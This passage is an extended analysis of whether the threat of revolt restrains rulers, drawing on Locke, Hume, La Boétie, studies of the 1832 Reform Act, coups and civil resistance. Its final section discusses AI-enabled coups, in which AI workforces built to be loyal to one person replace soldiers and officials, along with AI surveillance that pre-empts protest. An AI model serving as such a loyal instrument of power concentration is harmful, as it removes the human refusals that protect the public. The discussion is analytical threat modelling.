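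Outside observers can make fraud more public. Marinov and Hyde (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that reputable international monitors help citizens coordinate against a regime that cheats, and also discredit losers who claim fraud after a clean election. They find that patterns of protest after elections are consistent with this. But if one team of monitors calls an election fair and another calls it stolen, citizens may be no better able to coordinate than before.

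The published version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2011) added that a faction in control of the army may prefer to fight after losing an election, a danger that no monitor can remove. The faction has less reason to fight if it belongs to a party that can expect to win again later, but voters then have weaker control over whoever is in office. Fearon also found that if organisations in society can observe and announce how discontented people are, an incumbent may prefer fair elections to a system in which he provides public goods but faces a damaging rebellion every so often.

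### Why elites extend the vote

Fearon explained how elections survive once people expect them. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why a ruling elite would ever give other people the vote when it stands to lose by it. They observe that ordinary people can threaten a revolution only occasionally, for example after a war or a failed harvest. At such a moment the elite can use repression or make concessions. Repression may do the elite too much harm, so it would like to promise lower taxes or a share of the land. But once the danger passes, the elite will still be in power and free to break its promise. The people know this and may revolt while they can. Giving them the vote is more believable because it transfers power to them and is harder to reverse.

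Suppose the people can threaten revolution in one year out of ten, and in such a year the elite promises to pay them 10 units every year from then on. The people expect the elite to pay only in years when they can threaten revolution, so the promise is worth an average of 1 unit a year to them. If a revolution would be worth 3 units a year after its costs, they reject the promise and revolt. If the elite instead offers them the vote, and the vote would be worth 6 units a year to them, they accept it. The elite then gives up some of its wealth to avoid losing all of it.

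Acemoglu and Robinson expect elites to choose repression more often where inequality is high or where their wealth, such as land, is easy to tax, because democracy would then cost them more. Fearon objected that their argument doesn't require elections. A dictator with the income of the average citizen would set the same taxes as an elected government, so Fearon thought the theory might equally explain the dictatorship of the proletariat. The objection is fair, but it concerns the form that the transfer of power takes and doesn't challenge the claim that frightened elites give up power because nobody believes their promises.

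Fearon also thought coordination explains the timing of democratisation better than class conflict does. Between 1989 and 1992, the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half. Of the 31 transitions in those years, 18 happened outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It is unlikely that so many countries reached some critical level of income or equality in the same four years, and Fearon found it more plausible that people who saw a crowd bring down one dictator learned that they could do the same. But many dictators also lost their foreign backers when the Cold War ended, so the clustering doesn't show that imitation was the main cause.

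### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 allows a closer test. It moved parliamentary seats from decayed towns to the counties and the growing industrial cities, and it extended the vote from 2–3 to 4–6 per cent of the English population. Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister who introduced it, told the House of Lords that he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Grey had reason to use this argument with nervous lords even if he didn't fear revolution himself, so his words are weak evidence of anyone's motives.

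*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) looks for the effect of fear in election results. In the Swing riots, from August 1830 to the following spring, farm labourers across much of southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. The general election that followed in 1831 was in effect a referendum on Grey's reform bill. The study locates 2,818 riots and counts those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. It compares these counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies, allowing for each constituency's earlier voting record, type of franchise, economy and local patrons' influence.

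Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. Their average share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831, and Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. They call this about half of the increase, though by their figures it is nearer two-fifths.

Riots might have broken out mostly in places that were already turning towards reform, so Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots began at Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads. A town's walking time from Sevenoaks, in days, helps predict how many riots occurred nearby, and presumably had no other influence on how the town voted. By this method each riot added about 2.5 points, enough to account for the whole increase. This estimate is five times as large as the first one, which is a reason for caution, and walking time became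 a poor predictor of the riots once the analysis also included latitude and longitude. Other checks are more reassuring, since the riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect.

The way the riots spread is evidence of a coordination problem. Wheat was expensive throughout England, and Aidt and Franck found no sign that the depression was worse in the south-east than in the north. Yet labourers rose first in Kent and then along the main roads, as they saw or heard of others rising. This fits the economist Timur Kuran's theory that people hide their willingness to revolt while they think few others share it, so a minor event can set off a cascade.

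The rioters gained nothing from the Act. They were landless labourers with few clear political demands. Troops suppressed them, they went back to their old wages, and the new rules still gave them no vote. Aidt and Franck think voters feared that the rioters would become useful allies for people who wanted much more radical change, and that voters hoped a limited reform would satisfy the discontented members of the middle and upper classes who might lead them. If so, the elite made its concession to those who could have organised a revolution rather than to the rioters who had frightened it.

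Fear seems to have mattered less at an earlier stage. In March 1831 the House of Commons passed the bill's second reading by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, Aidt and Franck compared the votes of the 466 English members present with the unrest, petitions and public meetings in their areas. Rural riots had no detectable effect. Urban violence seemed to increase support for reform when they examined it alone, but the effect was no longer significant once they accounted for petitions and peaceful agitation. Members from counties that stood to gain seats were also more likely to vote for the bill. The two studies are compatible, because voters in 1831 lived near the riots, while many members of Parliament spent the winter in London.

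The later study treats peaceful agitation as an expression of opinion and violence as a sign of revolution, but the two are hard to separate. A politician can learn what his constituents want from a meeting of 10,000 people. Those who attend also learn how many others are willing to turn out, which they need to know before they risk a revolt. A member who voted for reform after such a meeting may have been persuaded by the speeches or worried by the size of the crowd.

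Britain was probably not unusual. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to pre-emptive democratic reforms elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

### Organisation and the revolution of 1688

People coordinate more easily if they already belong to the same organisations. Desierto and Koyama (2026) argue in *The political power of civil society* that it also matters who the members are. They distinguish political actors, whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, from ordinary citizens, who can only protest. In a democracy most voters are political actors, but in a dictatorship there may be very few. The ruler keeps political actors loyal with private rewards. Protests make those rewards more expensive to provide, and if they become too expensive, a rival can make them a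 better offer. Protesting is easier for people who are in a large crowd or have the backing of a large group.

Desierto and Koyama conclude that groups with both political actors and ordinary citizens are the most effective, since the same organisation can mobilise mass protests and persuade powerful members to change sides. Groups of political actors alone come next, though a rich ruler can buy them off. Groups of ordinary citizens alone are the weakest. They argue that organised parties with wide popular support were crucial to the successful and peaceful transfer of power in England in 1688. They find a similar pattern in the Philippines, where the Catholic Church had members at every level of society when protesters brought down Ferdinand Marcos in 1986.

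This is a formal model with historical illustrations, so it cannot establish how much the parties contributed in 1688. When William of Orange landed, everyone in England learned at the same moment that a revolt was under way and was backed by troops, which may have solved the coordination problem without much help from any party. The model's treatment of the Arab Spring is also too sweeping. Desierto and Koyama say that the protests did not cause political actors to defect, but the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt both fell in 2011 after their armies declined to save them.

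Allen Buchanan and Alexander Motchoulski, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish two settings in which revolutions occur. Revolutionaries in a Lockean context have institutions through which they can recruit enough people and direct them effectively, while those in a Hobbesian context have no such institutions. The American colonies were close to the Lockean context, and Russia, early in its revolution, was close to the Hobbesian one. A country can also move from one context to the other. In Iran, uncoordinated student protests became an organised mass movement when Ayatollah Khomeini drew on an existing network of religious institutions.

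People's ability to organise affects how well the threat of revolt restrains a ruler, as well as how revolutions turn out. People who can organise are more dangerous to a ruler, and they have less reason to fear what follows his fall because they can keep some order without him. Both effects make their threat more credible. A ruler who wants to be safe should therefore attack organisations first, or set up loyal ones to compete with them. Desierto and Koyama mention the Hitler Youth and Iran's Basij as organisations that autocratic regimes created for themselves.

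### Concessions and everyday restraint

The evidence from 1832 makes it likely that visible unrest can win concessions, at least from an elite that already contains reformers. Aidt and Franck note that Grey's party favoured reform before the riots began, and that Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually without them. Neither 1832 nor 1688 supports Locke's further claim that fear of revolt restrains rulers in ordinary years, as when a king considers collecting an illegal tax but decides against it because he is afraid of his subjects.

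Acemoglu and Robinson's theory poses a difficulty for Locke. In their account, the people need the vote because most of the time they cannot threaten the elite with revolt. If they could, the elite would have to keep its promises, and promises would be enough. So if the theory is right about a country, the prospect of revolt did little to restrain its rulers in quiet years before the reform. A defender of Locke could reply that occasional revolts win institutions, such as regular elections, that make the threat of revolt permanent. Once elections are regular, people no longer need a famine or a riot to bring them together, because the failure to hold an election would do so.

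It is hard to check whether the permanent threat of revolt restrains rulers. In Fearon's model, citizens don't protest when fear of them keeps the ruler honest, or when he takes everything and they have given up hope, so a calm country could be in either situation. Better evidence would come from cases where the chance of exposure changed and researchers could measure how rulers behaved. Fearon cites political scientist Susan Hyde's study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers went to polling stations more or less at random. In the first round, the incumbent received almost 6 per cent less on average at the stations they visited. The observers apparently reduced cheating, though whoever was responsible for it may have worried more about foreign opinion than about a revolt.

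## Why rulers have needed soldiers and officials

Even a people that rises together can lose if the king's soldiers are willing to shoot. The claim that the threat of revolution restrains rulers therefore assumes that a ruler needs other people to carry out his orders and that they may refuse. Locke seldom argued for this assumption. If a king could put down every rising by himself, his subjects' anger would be no danger to him.

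In the earlier example, a ruler gains 10 from an abuse and loses 50 if the people overthrow him. Whether he comes out ahead depends heavily on whether his soldiers obey him. Suppose the people revolt after half of all abuses, and a revolt succeeds eight times in ten if the soldiers refuse to fire, but only one time in twenty if they obey. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the soldiers will refuse, half of all revolts succeed and the ruler's average loss per abuse is 12.5, which is more than he gains. If he replaces these soldiers with a guard that would refuse only one time in ten, one revolt in eight succeeds and his average loss falls to about 3. He now gains from abuse, although the people are just as angry and just as ready to revolt.

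### The prince's "single strength"

Locke came closest to stating the premise in section 205, while explaining why a country can safely treat its prince's person as sacred. He thought a violent prince could do only a little harm with his own hands, because he was not able "by his single strength to subvert the laws" or oppress the people as a whole. A few private men might suffer now and then, but Locke thought public peace made up for this.

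The prince needs helpers to do more harm than he can do alone, and the law does not make them sacred. In section 206 Locke allowed subjects to resist anyone who uses unjust force, even someone carrying the king's commission. The king gets his authority from the law, so he cannot authorise anyone to break it, and an illegal command is "as void and insignificant, as that of any private man". An officer who obeys one acts at his own risk. This gives officers a reason to refuse, and a king whose officers all refused illegal orders could hardly oppress anybody. Locke did not draw that conclusion. He was reassuring royalists that people could resist the king's officers without endangering the king.

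Locke uses the premise again in section 177, replying to royalists who traced the English king's absolute power to the Norman Conquest of 1066. He answered that even a just conqueror gains no power over the men who conquered with him, who usually serve on terms and expect a share of the spoils. He complained that writers who forget these officers and soldiers turn their heroes into "arrant Draw-can-sirs", after a braggart in a 1671 comedy who walks into a battle and kills everyone on both sides. The joke depends on no real conqueror winning alone, though Locke's point was about rights, since he wanted to show that the Normans and their descendants were free men.

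Locke also knew that a prince can get people to help him by rewarding them with money and jobs, the "treasure and offices" of section 218.

Other passages fit the premise badly. In section 137 Locke wrote that a man exposed to the will of one ruler who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a man exposed to 100,000 separate individuals, because the ruler's force is "100,000 times stronger". This is true only if all 100,000 obey. In section 139 he held that an army needs absolute obedience, and that an officer may justly put a soldier to death for disputing even the most unreasonable order. In his example, a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but can't make him hand over a penny. An army trained this way seems unlikely to restrain a king.

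Locke's theory leaves room for a soldier to refuse. He justified blind obedience by its purpose, which is to preserve the army and the commonwealth, and an order to fire on a lawful parliament would defeat that purpose. In section 151 he also defined allegiance as "nothing but an obedience according to law", and held that a king who violates the law has no right to allegiance. But a soldier trained to obey without asking why may not recognise such an exception. Locke also opposed dividing the army between commanders who could check one another, because he thought that placing the public force under different commands would sooner or later cause "disorder and ruin" (section 148).

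### La Boétie and Hume on obedience

Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate who died in 1563, argued that rulers depend on their subjects in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, an essay he probably wrote at about eighteen. He asked why a million people would obey one man they hated. The tyrant, he wrote, "has only two eyes, only two hands, only one body". His subjects supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them, as well as the crops he plunders and the sons he sends to war. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie told them. He concluded that the tyrant would then fall without their having to fight him.

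This advice ignores the coordination problem. La Boétie explained obedience much better later in the essay. Five or six people influence the tyrant and share in his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and these place six thousand more in charge of provinces and finances, until millions have some stake in the regime. La Boétie thought that, in the end, almost as many people seem to gain from tyranny as would want liberty. This undermines his advice, because the people whose refusal would hurt the tyrant most are those who would lose most by refusing.

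La Boétie did not think a tyrant's favourites were safe. A tyrant can ruin them whenever he likes, and they know it, so they have often killed him first. La Boétie believed that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than had been saved by their guards.

David Hume reached a similar view with a shorter argument in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). The governed are always stronger than their governors, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion Hume meant people's belief that a government serves their interests, and their beliefs about who has a right to power and property. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his "mamalukes, or prætorian bands, like men, by their opinion". The mamluks were slave soldiers, and the praetorians were the emperor's guard.

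Hume argued that even fear of a ruler depends on opinion. A tyrant's own strength "can reach but a small way", so nobody would fear him without believing that others will do as he commands. Soldiers therefore face the same coordination problem as citizens, and may obey a ruler they all despise because each expects the others to obey.

Hume wrote in his essay that a favourable opinion gives a government great security if it prevails among most of the population "or among those who have the force in their hands". This is awkward for Locke, because if the second group is enough, a ruler who keeps his guards content has little need to please anyone else. His dependence on soldiers protects other people only if the soldiers care what happens to them, perhaps because their own families live in the same towns, or if the soldiers expect to share the ruler's punishment when he is overthrown.

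### Force, administration and revenue

Rulers have depended on soldiers and police to use force, on officials to run the state, and on the population for taxes and labour. Refusal takes effect fastest when it is soldiers who stop obeying. The political scientist Milan Svolik describes the fall of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). In December 1989, Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another town, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force against the population. Within three days Ceaușescu was a prisoner, and after a summary military trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

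Officials usually check a ruler more slowly than soldiers do, but he can't govern for long without people to collect his taxes, keep his records and judge his cases. James II had a large army in the spring of 1688 when he ordered the clergy to read out his declaration suspending the laws against Catholics and Protestant dissenters. Most of them didn't read it. Seven bishops petitioned against the order, James prosecuted them for seditious libel, and a jury acquitted them. His army was of little use in making the clergy read the declaration or the jury convict. Professionals did something similar in Sudan's revolution of 2019, when important unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the regime, as the political scientist Erica Chenoweth notes in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020).

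An official can also refuse without admitting it, by losing a file or applying a rule very slowly. This is harder for the ruler to punish than open defiance. But it does little to encourage other officials to refuse, because they can't tell it from ordinary incompetence.

Rulers depend on the taxes and labour of ordinary subjects, who can withhold them. Locke wrote in section 140 that governments "cannot be supported without great charge", and in section 193 that a conquered country would be worth nothing to its conqueror without inhabitants. How far subjects can use this dependence varies with what they are accustomed to accept. Hume observed that the sultan could take any individual's life but could not impose new taxes, while the French king could tax as he pleased but would find it dangerous to threaten individuals' lives. According to Chenoweth, strikes by Black workers in South Africa,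 together with boycotts and foreign sanctions, led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid.

Withholding labour works slowly, and strikers usually run short of food before their ruler does. A ruler with another source of income may hardly be affected. Charles II's need for money gave Parliament its strongest hold over him until 1681, when rising customs revenue and a secret subsidy from Louis XIV of France helped free him from it. A government that lives on oil exports today has similar independence, provided it can keep its oil workers working.

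### How dictators have lost power

La Boétie's suspicion of favourites has held up well. Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. His count excludes leaders who died naturally or were replaced through elections, votes by ruling bodies or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
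|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik defined insiders as members of the leader's inner circle, government or forces of repression, so the 205 cases include bloodless removals such as Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Coups are still the most common cause when he leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year. These numbers confirm that dictators depend on the people around them. They support Locke less, because insiders who remove a ruler may not care how he treated the people.

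Fear of insiders can make a ruler treat the people worse. Dorsch and Maarek (2015), in *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*, modeled a ruler who must enrich the elite to prevent a coup, for example by granting its members monopolies. This damages the economy and makes ordinary citizens more likely to revolt. In the model, the ruler's dependence on his supporters leads him to harm the public, whereas Locke's argument requires that dependence to restrain him.

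The same model also supports Locke in one respect. When hard times convince citizens that their ruler is bad, the elite may replace him before they revolt, because a new ruler calms them and lets the elite keep its privileges. Dorsch and Maarek found that coups in sub-Saharan Africa became more likely as popular unrest intensified, and a further test designed to separate cause from coincidence supported the link. They point to Egypt in 2013 and Burkina Faso in 2014, where the army removed a president after huge protests. So a ruler may have reason to fear protesters who could never overthrow him themselves, because his colleagues may remove him to appease them. Svolik's categories understate this influence, since a coup provoked by protesters still counts as the work of insiders.

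A coup usually replaces one autocrat with another, though, so the people seldom get the new legislative Locke thought they were entitled to. Dorsch and Maarek cite an estimate that 72 per cent of authoritarian breakdowns between 1950 and 2006 did not improve political institutions.

Coups have also become rarer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, argue that popular protest is becoming a more common way of removing autocrats, and attribute part of the fall in coups to changes in Western policy after the Cold War. Protest started from a low level. Saylor Academy cites a dataset in which nonviolent mass protest removed only 7 per cent of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, and coups removed a third. These shares are lower than Svolik's, probably because the dataset includes rulers who left office in a regular way.

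Some dictators escape the danger from insiders. Svolik explains that a ruler's allies can deter him from taking more power only by threatening to remove him, and if they aren't sure a rebellion would succeed, they may let a small seizure pass. After several of these, he can become too strong for them to remove, and Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising ended Muammar Gaddafi's rule, but none of them fell to his inner circle. They still needed thousands of soldiers and officials, but they didn't have to fear them, because each one was easy to replace and afraid to confide in the others.

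### Defections and the success of campaigns

Defection means that soldiers or officials refuse a ruler's orders or go over to the opposition. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) made it central to the study of protest with *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They asked why unarmed movements in countries such as Serbia, Georgia and Nepal had won major concessions while armed insurgencies in some of the same countries dragged on. They argued that unarmed movements attract more people, and more kinds of people, and so have more ties to those who keep the regime running, such as police officers, who may hesitate to fire on a crowd that could include a relative.

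Chenoweth later extended the count to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a national leadership or win territorial independence. Among the 565 that had ended, 51 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of violent ones succeeded. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak. During Serbia's successful campaign in 2000, the security forces disobeyed orders to shoot at demonstrators.

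Scholars dispute how much of this advantage comes from nonviolence itself, since people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless. The effect of defections is also hard to measure. According to Civic Resilience's *Why Nonviolence Works*, a guide to peaceful protest, nonviolent campaigns are 46 times more likely to succeed if they trigger defections in the security forces. This can't be a ratio of success rates unless campaigns without defections almost never win, because even a 3 per cent success rate multiplied by 46 exceeds 100 per cent. It may be a ratio of odds. Soldiers also often change sides because they can see that the regime is finished, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than cause it.

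Campaigns have recently become less successful. In the 1990s, as many as 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Chenoweth found that since 2010 fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, where Chenoweth works, now reports that about 90 per cent of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. This category is narrower, because a campaign can bring down a government without demanding democracy.

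Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they have wide support, but Chenoweth puts most of the blame on changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent since 2010. Chenoweth also argues that movements rely too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes. A Sunday march shows how many people are angry, but rulers depend on the people who run the tax offices and power stations, and they still go to work on Monday. Chenoweth may be too quick, however, to separate a movement's size from the government's skill. If informers and surveillance keep people at home, better repression will appear in the data as a smaller campaign.

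Rulers can still fail to get the obedience they expect. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* lists South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh as recent successes for democracy activists, and Hong Kong, Georgia and Venezuela as failures. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The troops did not open fire, and enough members got into the building to vote the decree down within hours. Locke would have recognised Yoon's use of force to keep the legislature from acting freely as an offence.

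### Armies that fire on crowds

Soldiers and police shoot at protesters much more often than these successes suggest. According to Chenoweth's figures, as summarised by Peace Science Digest, 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have faced some lethal violence, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006. Mass killings are less common, but between 1955 and 2013 they still occurred in 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns, compared with 68 per cent of violent ones. It seems that almost any regime can find someone willing to kill a few protesters. Getting men to kill thousands of unarmed people is harder.

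Rulers can improve their chances of surviving an uprising by choosing troops who have little in common with the protesters. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited many of its police from Sunnis abroad. When protesters from the country's Shia majority filled the capital in 2011, Saudi Arabia led troops into Bahrain to support the monarchy, and the protest movement failed. In Syria, President Bashar al-Assad filled the most important units with men from his own Alawite minority, who feared what would happen to their families if he fell. He answered a largely peaceful uprising in 2011 with military force and, later, chemical weapons. Thousands of other soldiers deserted, but this led to civil war rather than the government's quick collapse.

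A people can have the right to resist and vastly outnumber an army, yet still face soldiers who do not regard them as their own people. This is a serious objection to Locke. The claim that the threat of revolution restrains rulers is strongest where soldiers come from the same families and towns as the people resisting, but a ruler who means to abuse his power has an obvious reason to find soldiers without those ties.

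But as long as a ruler's new soldiers are people and not machines, he has only changed whom he depends on. Hume's two examples are the mamluks of Egypt and the praetorians of Rome. Egypt's sultans bought mamluks as boys from distant countries so that they would be loyal only to their master. In 1250 the mamluks killed the sultan and took Egypt for themselves. The praetorians murdered the emperor Pertinax in AD 193 and then auctioned the throne to the highest bidder. A small, privileged guard can coordinate much more easily than a whole people, so it may be a greater danger to the ruler than the crowd was. That danger does little to protect his subjects, since the praetorians killed Pertinax partly because he had tried to discipline them.

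A ruler who relies on foreign troops depends on the government that sends them. The communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made clear that his army would not rescue them. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for years with Russian and Iranian help. By late 2024 both allies had wars of their own. Assad's unpaid and exhausted conscripts abandoned their posts, and rebels took Damascus in less than two weeks. Several hundred thousand Syrians had died in the more than thirteen years since the uprising against him began.

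Bringing in outsiders can also turn a ruler's existing army against him. In September 1688 James II tried to place Irish Catholic recruits in an English regiment at Portsmouth. The regiment's lieutenant-colonel and five captains refused to take them, and James dismissed all six. When William of Orange landed two months later, James had the larger army but could no longer tell which of his officers would fight.

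## Whether the check survives when AI replaces soldiers and officials

James II could dismiss the officers at Portsmouth who refused his Irish recruits, but he then had to find other officers, who might refuse him too. Several researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could free rulers from this problem. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed every order, a ruler could lose the support of almost everyone around him and still govern. The prospect of revolt would then restrain him much less.

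### The argument from replaced personnel

Step by step, the argument is:

1. The threat of revolt restrains a ruler partly because his soldiers and officials can refuse to act against the people.
2. AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials.
3. The makers of such systems can build them to be loyal to one person.
4. Rulers will have reasons to use them.
5. Rulers will not come to depend as heavily on anyone else instead.

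If all five premises are true, a ruler who abuses his power has less to fear than rulers once did. The first premise includes the word "partly" because a ruler may also hold back from conscience or from fear of other governments, and AI need not change that. The conclusion also applies only to the restraint claim, since a people can keep its right to resist a ruler who no longer fears it.

Locke claimed that a ruler who commands 100,000 men is 100,000 times stronger than one man. This overstated the strength of a ruler with human soldiers, because some of them would disobey. It would be about right for a ruler with 100,000 machines that never disobeyed, and the prince's "single strength" would then be that of an army.

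Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues for the second and third premises. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning, administration and weapons design, and that can also control robots. A ruler has to win people's loyalty and keep it, but developers could make an AI workforce loyal to one person from the start. Robots and drones would replace soldiers, and AI systems would replace civil servants, who can now carry out an order half-heartedly, refuse it or tell a newspaper about it. Strikes would achieve little if the ruler could give the strikers' jobs to machines.

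The ruler could even use AI to replace the allies who helped him take power. A loyal AI workforce would therefore protect him from people inside his own regime, who have usually been a greater danger to dictators than popular uprisings.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe two ways that relying on human police and soldiers restrains a government. The government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, since the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues think automation would weaken both restraints. They call revolution the people's last resort, and warn that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government.

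On this account, automation would harm some peoples more than others. A people whose sons fill the army would lose a real protection, while Bahrain's Shia majority had much less of it to lose because they faced police from abroad.

### The effect on the ruler's calculation

In the earlier model, the ruler gained 10 from an abuse and lost 50 if he was overthrown, so only a chance of overthrow above 0.2 deterred him. Now suppose he has replaced enough of his soldiers with machines that only one revolt in ten succeeds. Even if the people revolt after every abuse, the chance of overthrow is 0.1 and his average loss is 5, which leaves him 5 ahead. Once a revolt's chance of success falls below 0.2, the people cannot deter him even by revolting every time.

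The people would not revolt every time. Someone who would risk her life at even odds may well stay at home when the odds are nine to one against her. If the people revolt after only one abuse in five, the chance of overthrow is 0.02 and the ruler's average loss is 1. To be deterred at those odds, he would have to lose more than 500 if overthrown, ten times as much as before.

He would also pay a lot for the machines. In the earlier example, spending 4 on repression left him 1 ahead. Machines that cost 7 would leave him 2 ahead, so he would choose them even at nearly twice the price.

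The ruler can get some of this benefit without replacing all his soldiers. In the original example, where the people revolted after half of all abuses, abuse would become worthwhile for him if the success rate of revolts fell from 50 to 39 per cent, since his expected loss would then be 9.75 and his gain 10. Forethought makes a similar point about coups, which have succeeded with only a few battalions when these could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

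Obedient machines would also make coordination harder. In the imaginary country of 100 citizens, 40 could unseat the ruler, so he had to keep 61 at home to be safe. If his machines raised the number needed to 90, he would only have to keep 11 at home.

### How surveillance stops a crowd from forming

A ruler who can prevent crowds from gathering needs fewer soldiers of any kind. Global Voices' commentary *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) says every protest movement starts "when strangers become visible to each other", and argues that AI surveillance targets this moment. It cites research that found cameras clustered where opposition parties organise rather than where ordinary crime is highest. According to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, at least 11 African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on such systems.

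Facial recognition makes protesters less safe in numbers. The police can arrest only so many people in an afternoon, but if they can film everybody and identify them later, they can make the arrests over the following month. In Fearon's model, with the values used earlier, a citizen will protest if the cost to him is no more than 8.1. If the likelihood of a later arrest raises that cost to 9, nobody will protest, even if each citizen is certain that all the others would.

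The best-known evidence that this works comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched reports of local unrest since the early 2010s with local police forces' purchases of facial-recognition AI. Police forces bought more of it in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Its effect was therefore hard to measure, because a simple comparison would have found the most AI in the most restless places. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which the police can't control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, some kinds of local weather make local unrest more likely.

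They found that such weather produced less unrest where the police already had more facial-recognition AI. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI, which is a large but not extreme difference, cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras without the AI did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI that other government departments had bought.

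The result has some weaknesses. The weather was random, but police forces chose whether to buy AI, so those that bought the most may also have been doing something else that kept people quiet. The result held when Beraja and colleagues allowed for police hiring and past unrest, but their estimate for AI without cameras is fairly imprecise. They also do not conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

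*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, helps explain why cameras achieve so little by themselves. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China, and compared their positions with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may just have moved down the road. But cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests overall, especially if they also had many cameras. According to the paper, cameras make people careful about where they stand, while the police can use facial recognition to identify organisers and arrest them before a protest grows. The city-wide result is a correlation, so it can't establish that facial recognition caused the difference.

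People still protest in China. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 acts of dissent in 2025, 44 per cent more than in 2024. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, take the rising numbers as a sign that digital control has limits. They cite protests over unpaid wages and seized land, and the protests against COVID lockdowns that spread across the country in 2022 despite heavy censorship.

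The numbers have since fallen. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The third quarter had 948, 33 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to 吳 (2026), in *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Freedom House connects the decline with heavier censorship and warns that it may not reflect how much dissent is actually taking place, so the figures should not be read as proof that surveillance works. But a hidden protest does little for Locke's check. If professional monitors can't find out about it, people in the next province probably can't either, and it gives them no reason to expect that others would join them.

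Most of these protests are no threat to the government. 吳 reports that workers led 44 per cent of those in the third quarter and homeowners 27 per cent. In October, nine builders in Shantou climbed onto the roof of an apartment block to demand their unpaid wages. Protests like theirs usually ask the authorities for help. They show that surveillance hasn't removed people's grievances, but not that the rulers still fear a revolution.

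*When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes how protesters in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia have adapted to surveillance by concealing their identities, organising in small, separate groups and choosing carefully when to be seen. These habits protect them from the police but make coordination somewhat harder, because other citizens have more trouble finding and joining a small masked group.

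A country with perfect surveillance might look peaceful, and outsiders could easily mistake the calm for consent. An MIT economist quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) expects autocracies to seem less violent as they get better at "chilling unrest before it happens".

### How much of the work AI can do

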